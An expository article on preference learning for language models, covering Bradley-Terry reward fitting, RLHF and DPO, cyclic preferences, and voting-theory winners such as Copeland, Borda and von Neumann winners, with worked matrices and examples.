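# Preference learning without a scalar reward: Copeland winners, von Neumann winners and self-play preference optimisation

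## Background: how pairwise comparisons train a language model

Developers first train a large language model on a vast body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). They then usually fine-tune it on answers that people have written to example prompts. Neither stage provides much information about which of two fluent, relevant answers a reader would prefer, and preference training adds that information. A person, or another model standing in for a person, picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. An algorithm then uses many thousands of these picks to make responses of the favoured kind more probable. The most common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers call the model being trained the policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to each prompt, and they call the model before preference training the reference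 policy.

Standard RLHF assumes that each response has a scalar reward, and that comparing two responses means comparing their rewards. This rules out cycles, in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Preferences might contain such cycles, and a family of methods developed mostly from 2023 onwards tries to do without the scalar reward assumption.

### Why raters compare instead of scoring

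In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players using comparisons rather than absolute scores, such as marks out of ten. Raters watched two clips, each one to two seconds long, and said which was better, that the two were equally good, or that they could not compare them. Each judgment took three to five seconds on average. The team found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, which is not surprising, since raters interpret a scale differently and one rater's standards may drift over an afternoon.

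The team also tested whether comparisons are a worse training signal than scores. In one test they replaced the comparisons with each clip's true total reward, which is what a perfectly consistent scorer would give. On the robotics tasks, learning from comparisons worked much better, probably because rewards there vary widely in scale, which makes the raw values hard for a network to match. On the Atari games, neither signal was consistently better. Comparisons are clearly more convenient, but the evidence that they make learning more efficient is more mixed.

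Comparisons also suit goals that nobody can write down. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, without anyone writing a formula for a good backflip. A helpful answer is harder to define than a backflip but about as easy to recognise. However, a single comparison records only which answer the rater preferred, not how strongly, so a rater who slightly prefers A and a rater who finds B offensive produce the same data.

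### The three steps of standard RLHF

**Collecting pairs.** Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts and released a dataset of 64,832 comparisons. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended it to general instructions and produced InstructGPT, a fine-tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-3. They hired about 40 contractors and, to save time, had each one rank between four and nine responses to a prompt. A ranking of $K$ responses yields $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so each list gives between 6 and 36 comparisons. Pairs from the same list cannot form a cycle because they all follow a single order, so conflicts can arise only between lists.

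People comparing the same pair of outputs often disagree. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and the researchers in the summarisation project agreed among themselves 73% of the time. These rates alone are not enough to tell whether the disagreements come from carelessness or real differences in taste.

**Fitting a reward.** The next step turns the pairs into scores by way of the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write $r(x,y)$ for the reward of response $y$ to prompt $x$. If two responses to the same prompt have rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, the model sets the probability that a rater prefers the first to

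$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2),$$

where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the logistic function. Only the difference counts. Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Elo ratings in chess work on the same principle, with the difference between two players' points predicting how often one beats the other. One way to motivate the formula, which Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, set out, is to suppose that a rater perceives each response's true reward plus a random error and picks whichever total is larger. If the errors are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution, the logistic formula drops out exactly.

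In practice the reward model is a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Developers train it by maximum likelihood, adjusting it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. This means minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over all pairs, where $y_w$ is the winner and $y_l$ is the loser. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change this average, so developers fix the zero point by convention.

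Reward models predict the choices of new raters reasonably well. Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 72.4% of choices in the training groups and 69.6% in the group left out. But all the labellers had passed the same screening test and worked from shared instructions, so the small drop is weak evidence of how well the models would predict the wider public's choices.

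**Optimising the policy.** The last step trains the policy to produce responses with high reward, less a charge for moving away from the reference policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The second term is the KL penalty, weighted by $\beta$. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is the average, over responses generated by the new policy $\pi$, of the logarithm of the ratio of each response's probability under $\pi$ to its probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It is zero when the two policies are identical. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. They also trained a series of policies under weaker and weaker penalties and asked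 labellers to judge the summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but further optimisation made them worse, until the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

In theory, the objective has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and rescales so that the total is one. Small reward gaps can therefore have large effects. If $\beta = 0.1$ and two responses' rewards differ by 0.5, which under Bradley-Terry corresponds to a 62% preference, the odds between them shift by a factor of $e^5$, about 148, so a modest majority among raters can become near-certainty in the model's output. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, make the general point that policy optimisation magnifies errors that looked minor during reward learning.

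Even so, the recipe worked. Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which has more than a hundred times as many parameters.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, rearranged the exact solution to express the reward in terms of the policy, so that $r(x,y)$ equals $\beta \log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when the reward of one response is subtracted from the reward of another response to the same prompt. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss that trains the policy directly on the pairs, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is simpler to run and takes less compute, but it still assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry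 model.

### The preference matrix and the preference model

Suppose one sets rewards aside and simply writes down how often each response beats each other response. For a fixed prompt this gives a table, the preference matrix. Here is one for three responses, where each entry is the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers the response in the row to the response in the column:

| | A | B | C |
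|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| **B** | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| **C** | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Entries facing each other across the diagonal sum to one, and a response ties with itself. One response beats another when its entry is above one half. (Some papers rescale the entries to run from −1 to 1, which puts a tie at zero and changes nothing else.)

The matrix can represent more than a list of rewards can. Ten responses make 45 pairs, each with a win probability anywhere between 0 and 1, while ten rewards supply only nine meaningful numbers, since the zero point is arbitrary. Bradley-Terry computes all 45 probabilities from the rewards, which restricts how they can combine. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, then A has to beat C 88% of the time. Real raters might prefer A to C 75% or 95% of the time, and no choice of rewards would reproduce all three figures.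 So the Bradley-Terry assumption can fail even when preferences rank the responses consistently from best to worst.

A language model has too many possible responses to a prompt for anyone to write out the whole matrix, so a preference model computes entries on demand. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) defines a preference model as a function that takes a prompt and two responses and returns the probability that a random person prefers the first. Developers can train one on the same pairs that would otherwise train a reward model, or prompt an existing language model to say which of two answers is better. The Bradley-Terry formula turns any reward model into a preference model, but not every preference model can be derived from a reward model this way.

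Munos and colleagues point out a second difference. A reward, like an Elo score, rates a response against a field of other responses, so when Bradley-Terry does not hold exactly, the fitted rewards depend on which responses were in the training data. A preference model compares only the two responses it is given, which makes it much less sensitive to the choice of training responses.

### Why no scalar reward fits a cycle

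In the table above A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Preferences of this shape are intransitive, or cyclic. Suppose some reward $r$ gave the higher number to the winner of each contest:

1. A beats B, so $r(A) > r(B)$.
2. B beats C, so $r(B) > r(C)$, and therefore $r(A) > r(C)$.
3. C beats A, so $r(C) > r(A)$, which contradicts line 2.

*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) gives the same argument for a cycle among four options. The argument doesn't depend on the logistic curve, so it applies to any model that turns a difference in reward into a probability through an increasing function. No such model can represent the cycle, a limitation that *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes as a decisive disadvantage of the whole class. A bigger network or a larger dataset does not remove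 this limitation.

When preferences form a cycle, training still returns the best available fit. For the table above, with every pair equally common in the data, symmetry forces the best Bradley-Terry fit to give A, B and C the same reward. The fitted model then predicts even odds for each pair, although one response in each pair wins two to one, and maximising the reward favours none of the three. Slight imbalances change this result. Munos and colleagues give an example with three types of rater whose pooled preferences cycle. Maximising the fitted reward selects one response exclusively if one type is slightly rarer than the others, and a different response exclusively if that type is slightly more common.

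### One person's cycle and a crowd's cycle

A cyclic table can arise in two ways, which have different implications. The first is that a single rater has cyclic preferences. Work on preference learning commonly cites the psychologist Amos Tversky, who reported in 1969 that people can make inconsistent choices when several factors bear on a decision. For example, a rater might compare responses on accuracy, clarity and brevity, and pick whichever is better on two of the three. If the responses rank A, B, C on accuracy, B, C, A on clarity and C, A, B on brevity, the rater will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, despite applying the same sensible rule each time.

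The second way needs no such rater. Take three people, each with a complete and consistent ranking:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater 1** | A | B | C |
| **Rater 2** | B | C | A |
| **Rater 3** | C | A | B |

Raters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, raters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and raters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each majority is two to one, so pooling the raters gives the cyclic matrix shown earlier. This is known as Condorcet's paradox. A scalar reward can describe each rater's ranking (3 for the first choice, 2 for the second, 1 for the third), but no scalar reward can describe the pooled preferences of all three.

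A single person's cycle is arguably a mistake that more time or clearer instructions would remove. In the three-rater example, nobody has made a mistake, so training the raters better would leave the cycle in place, and collecting more judgments from the same population would only measure it more precisely. Standard RLHF does not treat this case separately. Halpern and colleagues describe the usual reading, in which annotators are interchangeable and their conflicts are noise around a shared truth. Where the conflicts are real, fitting the reward involves more than estimation, because it also determines whose preference prevails. The loss function then acts as a voting rule, though few people would think to look for one there.

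Researchers disagree about how often either sort of cycle occurs in real feedback. But a training method does something with a cycle whether or not its designers planned for one, so the question of what training should aim at arises either way. If one response beats every other head to head, it is a natural target. When there is a cycle at the top, no such response exists, and the candidates to replace it include the response with the best overall score, the one that wins the most contests, and a mixture of responses that no rival beats more than half the time.

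## What "best" can mean when preferences form a cycle

Most definitions of a winner that language-model researchers now use come from voting theory, where Condorcet and Borda argued about them in the eighteenth century. To state them, we fix a prompt and $n$ possible responses, and write $P(a,b)$ for the entry in row $a$ and column $b$ of the preference matrix.

### Rules that select responses

A **Condorcet winner** is a response $c$ that beats every other response:

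$$P(c,b) > \tfrac12 \quad \text{for every } b \neq c.$$

There is at most one, since two would have to beat each other, and when the top responses form a cycle there is none.

The **Smith set** extends the idea to groups. It is the smallest non-empty set $S$ whose members each beat everything outside it:

$$P(a,b) > \tfrac12 \quad \text{for every } a \in S \text{ and } b \notin S.$$

If a Condorcet winner exists, it is the only member of the Smith set. If the top responses form a cycle, the Smith set contains the whole cycle, so it rules out weaker responses but does not pick one from the cycle.

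A **Copeland winner** wins the largest number of pairwise contests. With half a point for a tie, as in *Smoothed Analysis of Social Choice, Revisited* (2022), it is

$$\arg\max_a \Big( \#\{b \neq a : P(a,b) > \tfrac12\} + \tfrac12\, \#\{b \neq a : P(a,b) = \tfrac12\} \Big).$$

Counting wins minus losses gives the same order. Some authors count only outright wins, which can give a different winner when there are ties. In every version, a contest won with 51% of raters counts as much as a unanimous one. Small shifts in close contests can therefore change the ranking, as *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) points out.

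A **Borda winner** has the highest average win probability against the other responses:

$$\arg\max_a \; \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{b \neq a} P(a,b).$$

The Borda winner depends on margins, so a response can make up for a narrow loss with a large win elsewhere. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Blue beats both red and green by three votes to two, so it is the Condorcet winner. But red beats green by five votes to none, which gives red 7 of the 10 votes in its two contests, against 6 for blue. Red is therefore the Borda winner, although most of the group ranked blue first.

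The **Simpson-Kramer winner** is the response whose worst contest is least bad:

$$\arg\max_a \; \min_{b \neq a} P(a,b).$$

This rule selects a Condorcet winner whenever there is one, but in a cycle it can select a response that loses to every other. Suppose a large population divides evenly among the three raters' rankings from the previous section, so that A, B and C each lose one contest by two to one. Suppose also that 45% of each group put a fourth response, D, first and 55% put it last. D loses to A, B and C with 45% of the vote each time, whereas each of the others gets only 33% in its worst contest. The Simpson-Kramer winner is therefore D. *Split Cycle* (2020), a paper on voting methods, lists this as a known defect of the rule, along with the fact that it can select a winner outside the Smith set, which here is A, B and C.

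A Copeland winner always belongs to the Smith set, because each member of the set beats every response outside it, while an outsider can beat only other outsiders and so wins at least one fewer contest. The Borda and Simpson-Kramer rules can choose a response outside the set. In the colour example, the Smith set contains only blue, but the Borda winner is red.

### A distribution that no response beats

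When no Condorcet winner exists, any single response that a rule selects will lose to, or at best tie with, some other response. This changes if the winner can be a probability distribution. Let $w(a)$ be the probability of drawing response $a$. The distribution $w$ is a **von Neumann winner** if

$$\sum_a w(a)\,P(a,b) \;\geq\; \tfrac12 \quad \text{for every response } b.$$

A response drawn from $w$ wins at least half the time against any fixed rival, and so also against any randomly drawn rival, since that win rate is an average over fixed rivals. For the cycle among A, B and C, equal weights achieve this. Against A, for instance, the mixture wins $(1/2 + 1/3 + 2/3)/3 = 1/2$ of the time.

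A von Neumann winner always exists. The proof in Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, treats the comparison as a game between two players:

1. Each player chooses a distribution over responses, $w$ for the first and $u$ for the second. Each draws a response, and a random rater picks the better one. Rescale the win probabilities to run from −1 to 1 by setting $M(a,b) = 2P(a,b) - 1$. The first player's expected score is $V(w,u) = \sum_{a,b} w(a)\,u(b)\,M(a,b)$, and the second player's is the negative of that, so the game is zero-sum.
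2. Since $M(a,b) = -M(b,a)$, exchanging the two distributions flips the sign of the score: $V(w,u) = -V(u,w)$. The game is symmetric, and neither player has an advantage.
3. Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 covers every zero-sum game with finitely many options. It states that $\max_w \min_u V(w,u) = \min_u \max_w V(w,u)$. Call this common number $v$, the value of the game.
4. By step 2, the right-hand side equals $\min_u \max_w \big[-V(u,w)\big] = -\max_u \min_w V(u,w) = -v$. So $v = -v$, and the value is zero.
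5. The $w$ that attains the maximum therefore scores at least zero against every $u$, which means that it wins at least half the time.

The number of possible texts up to a given length is finite, so the theorem applies to language models. The proof does not require preferences to be transitive. For a short list of responses, linear programming finds the winning distribution efficiently.

If there is a Condorcet winner $c$, it is the only von Neumann winner. Always playing $c$ qualifies because $c$ beats every other response and ties with itself. Any other distribution $w$ gives positive probability to responses other than $c$. Against $c$, $w$ ties when it draws $c$ and wins less than half the time when it draws anything else, so it wins less than half the time overall and is not a von Neumann winner. A von Neumann winner can therefore involve randomisation only when no single response beats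 all the others.

A similar argument shows that a von Neumann winner gives no probability to responses outside the Smith set. If a distribution did, a second distribution could beat it by dropping those responses and keeping the relative weights of the rest, or by using any responses in the Smith set if the first gave them no weight. The second distribution would tie with the part of the first inside the Smith set and beat the part outside it. In the example with the three-way cycle and response D, the von Neumann winner gives A, B and C a third each and gives no probability to D, the Simpson-Kramer winner.

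These definitions concern one prompt, but developers train one model for all prompts. Dudík and colleagues therefore compare whole policies. In their preference matrix, the entry for two policies is the probability that the first policy's answer beats the second's, averaged over prompts. This matrix has the same symmetry, so the same proof shows that some distribution over policies is a von Neumann winner. Swamy and colleagues note that developers can use such a distribution without storing several policies, because a single policy can give each response its average probability under the mixture.

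If a policy can choose any distribution over answers for each prompt, it can be a von Neumann winner overall by playing the von Neumann winner on every prompt. Real networks are less flexible, and averaging over prompts can then create new cycles. Suppose three prompts are equally common, and every rater ranks the answers of policies A, B and C in the order A, B, C on the first prompt, B, C, A on the second and C, A, B on the third, as in Condorcet's paradox. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A on two of the three prompts each, even though the raters agree on every prompt.

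### Five responses on which the rules disagree

Dudík and colleagues constructed a matrix of five options to show how far apart the winners can be. Read the options as five responses to one prompt. With their scores converted to win probabilities, the matrix is:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.025 |
| **2** | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.75 |
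| **3** | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.75 |
| **4** | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| **5** | 0.975 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Every response loses at least once, so there is no Condorcet winner. The Smith set doesn't narrow the choice either, because it contains all five responses. Response 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3 and 3 beats 1, while 1 also beats 4, 4 beats 5 and 5 beats 1. These two cycles link all five responses, so no smaller group beats everything outside it.

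The other rules for single responses need only the rows of the matrix:

| Response | Beats | Copeland score | Borda score | Worst contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 2, 4 | 2 | (0.75 + 0.25 + 0.75 + 0.025)/4 = 0.444 | 0.025, against 5 |
| **2** | 3, 5 | 2 | (0.25 + 0.75 + 0.4 + 0.75)/4 = 0.538 | 0.25, against 1 |
| **3** | 1, 5 | 2 | (0.75 + 0.25 + 0.4 + 0.75)/4 = 0.538 | 0.25, against 2 |
| **4** | 2, 3, 5 | 3 | (0.25 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.75)/4 = 0.55 | 0.25, against 1 |
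| **5** | 1 | 1 | (0.975 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25)/4 = 0.431 | 0.25, against 2, 3 and 4 |

Response 4 is both the Copeland winner and the Borda winner. (Dudík and colleagues include each response's tie with itself in the Borda average, which moves every score slightly towards one half but doesn't change the order.) The Simpson-Kramer rule eliminates only response 1 and leaves responses 2, 3, 4 and 5 tied, since each has a worst result of 25%.

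The von Neumann winner plays responses 1, 2 and 3 with probability one third each. To check this, average the first three entries in each column:

- Against response 1, it wins (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.75)/3 = 0.5.
- Against response 2, it wins (0.75 + 0.5 + 0.25)/3 = 0.5.
- Against response 3, it wins (0.25 + 0.75 + 0.5)/3 = 0.5.
- Against response 4, it wins (0.75 + 0.4 + 0.4)/3 = 0.517.
- Against response 5, it wins (0.025 + 0.75 + 0.75)/3 = 0.508.

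The equal mixture of responses 1, 2 and 3 is the only von Neumann winner. It ties with each of those three and beats 4 and 5, so any distribution that gives weight to 4 or 5 would lose to it. Responses 1, 2 and 3 form a cycle in which each beats the next 75% of the time, so any unequal mixture of them would lose to one of the three.

The von Neumann winner gives no probability to response 4, even though that response wins the most contests and has the best average. Response 4 beats responses 2 and 3 by only 60 to 40 and loses to response 1 by 75 to 25, so against an equal mixture of the three, its large loss outweighs its two small wins. If it had beaten 2 and 3 63% of the time instead of 60%, the equal mixture would have won only (0.75 + 0.37 + 0.37)/3 = 49.7% of contests against it and would no longer have been a von Neumann winner.

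The five-option matrix is a deliberately awkward case, and such a complete split seems to be rare. Dudík and colleagues also sampled over a million preference matrices from a Microsoft dataset of web-search ranking functions. In more than 99.9% of them, the von Neumann winner gave positive probability to at least one Copeland winner. It never mixed more than five options, and in the vast majority of cases it used one or three. The options were ranking functions and the preferences came from a model of how users click, so these figures are only suggestive for human judgments of text.

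### Names that mean different things

"Minimax" is the most confusing name in this literature. In voting theory, it usually means the Simpson-Kramer rule. *Split Cycle* lists that rule simply as "Minimax", and *The Schulze Method of Voting* (2018) calls it the "Simpson-Kramer MinMax method". In machine learning, Swamy and colleagues use "minimax winner" for the distribution that Dudík and colleagues call a von Neumann winner, and they credit it jointly to Kreweras, Simpson, Kramer and Fishburn. The formulas do look alike:

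$$\max_a \min_b P(a,b) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_w \min_b \sum_a w(a)\,P(a,b).$$

Both formulas maximise the worst-case win rate, the left-hand one over single responses and the right-hand one over distributions. The left-hand formula is the Simpson-Kramer rule if contests of a response with itself are left out. On the five-response matrix, the best worst-case win rate is 25% for a single response and 50% for a distribution. Response 1 is the only response that Simpson-Kramer eliminates, but the von Neumann winner gives it a probability of one third.

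The term "Copeland" has a similar problem. Swamy and colleagues define the Copeland winner as the response with the largest row sum in a matrix rescaled to run from −1 to 1. In their example, every contest is either unanimous or tied, so the row sum equals wins minus losses and agrees with the usual count. With graded probabilities, the row sum also depends on the size of each win, so it is a rescaled Borda score. In the colour example, blue wins both its contests and is the Copeland winner in the usual sense, but red has the larger row sum.

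This affects how to read two claims by Swamy and colleagues. They liken reward-based RLHF to computing a Copeland winner, which fits their row-sum definition because a Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by Borda score under ideal conditions. They also call the minimax winner a strict generalisation of the Copeland winner, because the minimax winner is the best policy whenever a reward explains the preferences. When no reward does, the minimax winner can give the Copeland winner no weight, as happens with response 4 in the five-response matrix, which is the Copeland winner under either definition.

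Social choice theorists call a von Neumann winner a "maximal lottery", where a lottery is a probability distribution over options. According to *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015), several authors use a variant that replaces each majority margin with its sign before solving the game, so that a bare majority counts as much as a unanimous one. On the five-response matrix, this variant gives responses 1, 3 and 4 a probability of one third each, because response 1 beats 4, 4 beats 3 and 3 beats 1, while responses 2 and 5 each lose to two of the three. The mixture now includes the Copeland winner, which the game with margins excludes, and no longer includes response 2. So a large part of the disagreement between the Copeland and von Neumann winners on this matrix comes from whether margins count, and only part of it from whether the winner may be a distribution.

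### Where the von Neumann winner came from

Brandl and colleagues trace maximal lotteries to Germain Kreweras, who considered them in 1965 and used only the sign of each majority. *Probabilistic Social Choice Based on Simple Voting Comparisons* (Fishburn, 1984) proposed them independently and developed the theory further. Fishburn's procedure uses paired votes to build a lottery that is "socially as preferred as every other lottery" and draws the winner from it. He allowed many ways of weighting a majority by its size, including using only its sign or weighting it in direct proportion. He also showed that the procedure never selects a Pareto dominated option, one for which another option is at least as good for everyone and better for someone.

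Brandl and colleagues report that political scientists rediscovered the idea in 1992, economists in 1993, mathematicians in 1995 and computer scientists in 2010. The computer scientists, Ronald Rivest and Emily Shen, recommended it for practical use in elections and thought it was probably easier to implement than instant-runoff voting.

Dudík and colleagues introduced the concept to preference learning in 2015 and named it the "von Neumann winner". They were studying dueling bandits, in which a learner tries to find the best option by repeatedly picking two and seeing which one wins. A search engine does something like this when it mixes two rankings of results and records which ranking's links users click. Earlier work had mostly assumed that a Condorcet winner exists, which Dudík and colleagues argued was unrealistic for large sets of policies. In 2023, Munos and colleagues applied the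 game to language models and aimed for its Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player gains by changing strategy alone. Without a KL penalty, that equilibrium is again the von Neumann winner, and Maura-Rivero and colleagues later made the link with maximal lotteries explicit.

In social choice theory, Brandl and colleagues proved that, under some background conditions such as continuity, the rule that returns all maximal lotteries is the only one with two consistency properties. The first is that if two groups of voters both accept a lottery, the combined group accepts it too. The second is that adding variants of one option leaves the probabilities of the other options unchanged, and the variants divide their share as they would if they were the only options. Their proof applied to electorates described only by the fraction of voters who hold each ranking. *Consistent Probabilistic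 Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) extended the result to the standard setting with a finite number of individual voters.

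## The case for keeping a scalar reward

Even when preferences form a cycle, the rewards from a Bradley-Terry fit have a definite meaning, which comes from the Borda count.

### A fitted reward ranks responses by Borda score

Suppose that raters compare all pairs among $n$ responses equally often, that the data are unlimited, and that the reward model is flexible enough to give each response any number. The Bradley-Terry fit then minimises

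$$L(r) = -\sum_{a \neq b} P(a,b)\,\log \sigma(r_a - r_b).$$

The order of the fitted rewards follows in three steps:

1. Differentiate with respect to one response's reward. Since $P(a,b) + P(b,a) = 1$, the result simplifies to $\partial L/\partial r_a = \sum_{b \neq a} \big[\sigma(r_a - r_b) - P(a,b)\big]$.
2. At the minimum this is zero, so $\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma(r_a - r_b) = \sum_{b \neq a} P(a,b)$. The fitted model gets each response's total of wins right, even if it gets individual contests wrong.
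3. Add one half to both sides for the response's tie with itself. The left side becomes $f(r_a)$, where $f(t) = \sum_b \sigma(t - r_b)$ is the same increasing function for every response. So a response with a larger total of wins has a higher reward.

The total in step 2 is $n-1$ times the Borda score, so the fitted rewards rank the responses by Borda score. On the five-response matrix of the previous section, the fit ranks response 4 first. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation in step 2 to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) restated the result for RLHF, with a small penalty on large rewards that keeps them finite when one response wins every contest.

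Borda order is a reasonable result from contradictory data. According to Halpern and colleagues, it favours responses that hold up against many alternatives and that no group of raters strongly objects to. The standard complaint is that this rewards bland answers over distinctive ones. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) describes the fit as the closest transitive approximation to the data, which is easy to interpret when the comparisons are balanced. It adds that the misfit is most severe for plain win-or-lose outcomes, the usual form of preference data.

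### When some pairs are more common than others

Real datasets are rarely balanced. If a share $q(a,b)$ of the comparisons is between $a$ and $b$, the condition in step 2 becomes $\sum_{b \neq a} q(a,b)\big[\sigma(r_a - r_b) - P(a,b)\big] = 0$, and the function in step 3 is no longer the same for every response. The argument still holds if developers draw both responses independently from one distribution, but the order is then a weighted Borda order, in which opponents that are sampled more often count for more. Other sampling schemes don't guarantee such an order.

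Take the cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. With balanced data all three rewards are equal. Now suppose that raters compare A with B twice as often as they compare either of the other pairs. Solving the equations gives:

| Response | Share of its contests won | Fitted reward | Probability after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 56% | 0.134 | 75% |
| **B** | 44% | −0.134 | 5% |
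| **C** | 50% | 0 | 20% |

The last column assumes a reference policy that gives each response probability 1/3 and a KL penalty with $\beta = 0.1$. A ranks first, and the model predicts that A beats C 53% of the time, although raters prefer C to A by two to one. If B against C were the most common pair instead, B would rank first, even though the raters' preferences were the same. More data with the same mix of pairs would only make the result more certain. *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) likewise observes that in rock-paper-scissors, if one pairing is the most common, Bradley-Terry ranks the winner of that pairing first.

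The response with the highest reward can depend on sampling even when the preferences contain no cycle. In the earlier example with three colours, blue narrowly beat both rivals, but red was the Borda winner because everyone preferred it to green. Language models often produce near-duplicates, which can change this result. If the pool of responses held four paraphrases of blue instead of one, contests with green would carry less weight and blue would have the highest reward. Four paraphrases of red would also make blue win, for the same reason.

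Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, constructed a case in which a fitted reward loses accuracy on a rarely compared pair. In a version with round numbers, responses A, B and C have rewards of 1, 0 and 5 for 97% of users, and 0, 5 and 0 for the other 3%. Each user's choices follow Bradley-Terry exactly, and 71% of choices between A and B favour A. But suppose C appears in the data about 150 times as often as A or B. Then nearly all the evidence about A and B comes from comparisons with C, where B wins 3.6% of the time and A wins 3.2%, so the fit ranks B above A. This does no harm if the policy can answer C, but if the reference policy almost never produces C, training moves the policy towards B rather than A.

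Defenders can reply that developers control the sampling. Halpern and colleagues describe a version of the Bradley-Terry loss that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours, which keeps the rewards stable when near-duplicates enter the pool, but someone has to decide how to measure closeness. The example of Gölz and colleagues also relies on a large difference between the responses in the comparison data and those the reference policy produces. They leave open how badly reward-based training can do when the two match.

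### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the Borda result to study hidden context, their term for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, instructions or mood. In their main example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. These customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. This benefits most users slightly but deprives some low-income students of information they need to afford college.

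Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a response's Borda score equals the average percentile at which raters place it, so an intense preference counts for little more than a mild one. If the variation between raters is independent and has the same distribution for every response, the fitted order still matches the order of average utility. The Pell Grant case violates this condition because raters differ far more about the grant than about other content.

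This argument against scalar rewards is weaker than it looks. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons, even with unlimited data. If the only choice is whether to mention the grant, leaving it out is the Condorcet winner, and every rule in the previous section selects it. *AnyRank* (2026), a paper on ranking policies by their test scores, gives a similar example. A policy that scores 1 in 70% of trials and 0 in the rest wins 70% of its comparisons with one that always scores 0.8 or 0.9. Bradley-Terry therefore ranks the first policy higher, although it averages 0.70 and the second averages 0.85. Any method that uses only who won each comparison would have the same problem.

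A partial remedy that keeps the scores is to predict a distribution of them for each response instead of one number. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this by training reward models on a public Anthropic dataset in which raters judged half the pairs on helpfulness and half on harmlessness. They then tried the models on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the helpfulness half scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52.4% of these prompts, one trained on the harmlessness half for 3.7%, and one trained on everything for 25.1%. Ranking responses by the low end of the predicted distribution cut the rate to 13.4%, while accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. The team did not train chatbots with these reward models.

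### Cost and noise

A reward model scores $n$ responses in $n$ calls, while comparing every pair takes $n(n-1)/2$. For 64 responses, that is 64 calls with a reward model and 2,016 with pairwise comparison. Comparing each response with only four opponents would reduce the 2,016 calls to 256 but make the estimate noisier. Swamy and colleagues, who propose a pairwise method, acknowledge that it must sample at least two responses to a prompt before it can score either. In their robotics experiments, they avoided most of the extra work by comparing each new attempt with a stored queue of 10 to 100 earlier ones. This doesn't carry over to language models, where each prompt needs its own set of responses.

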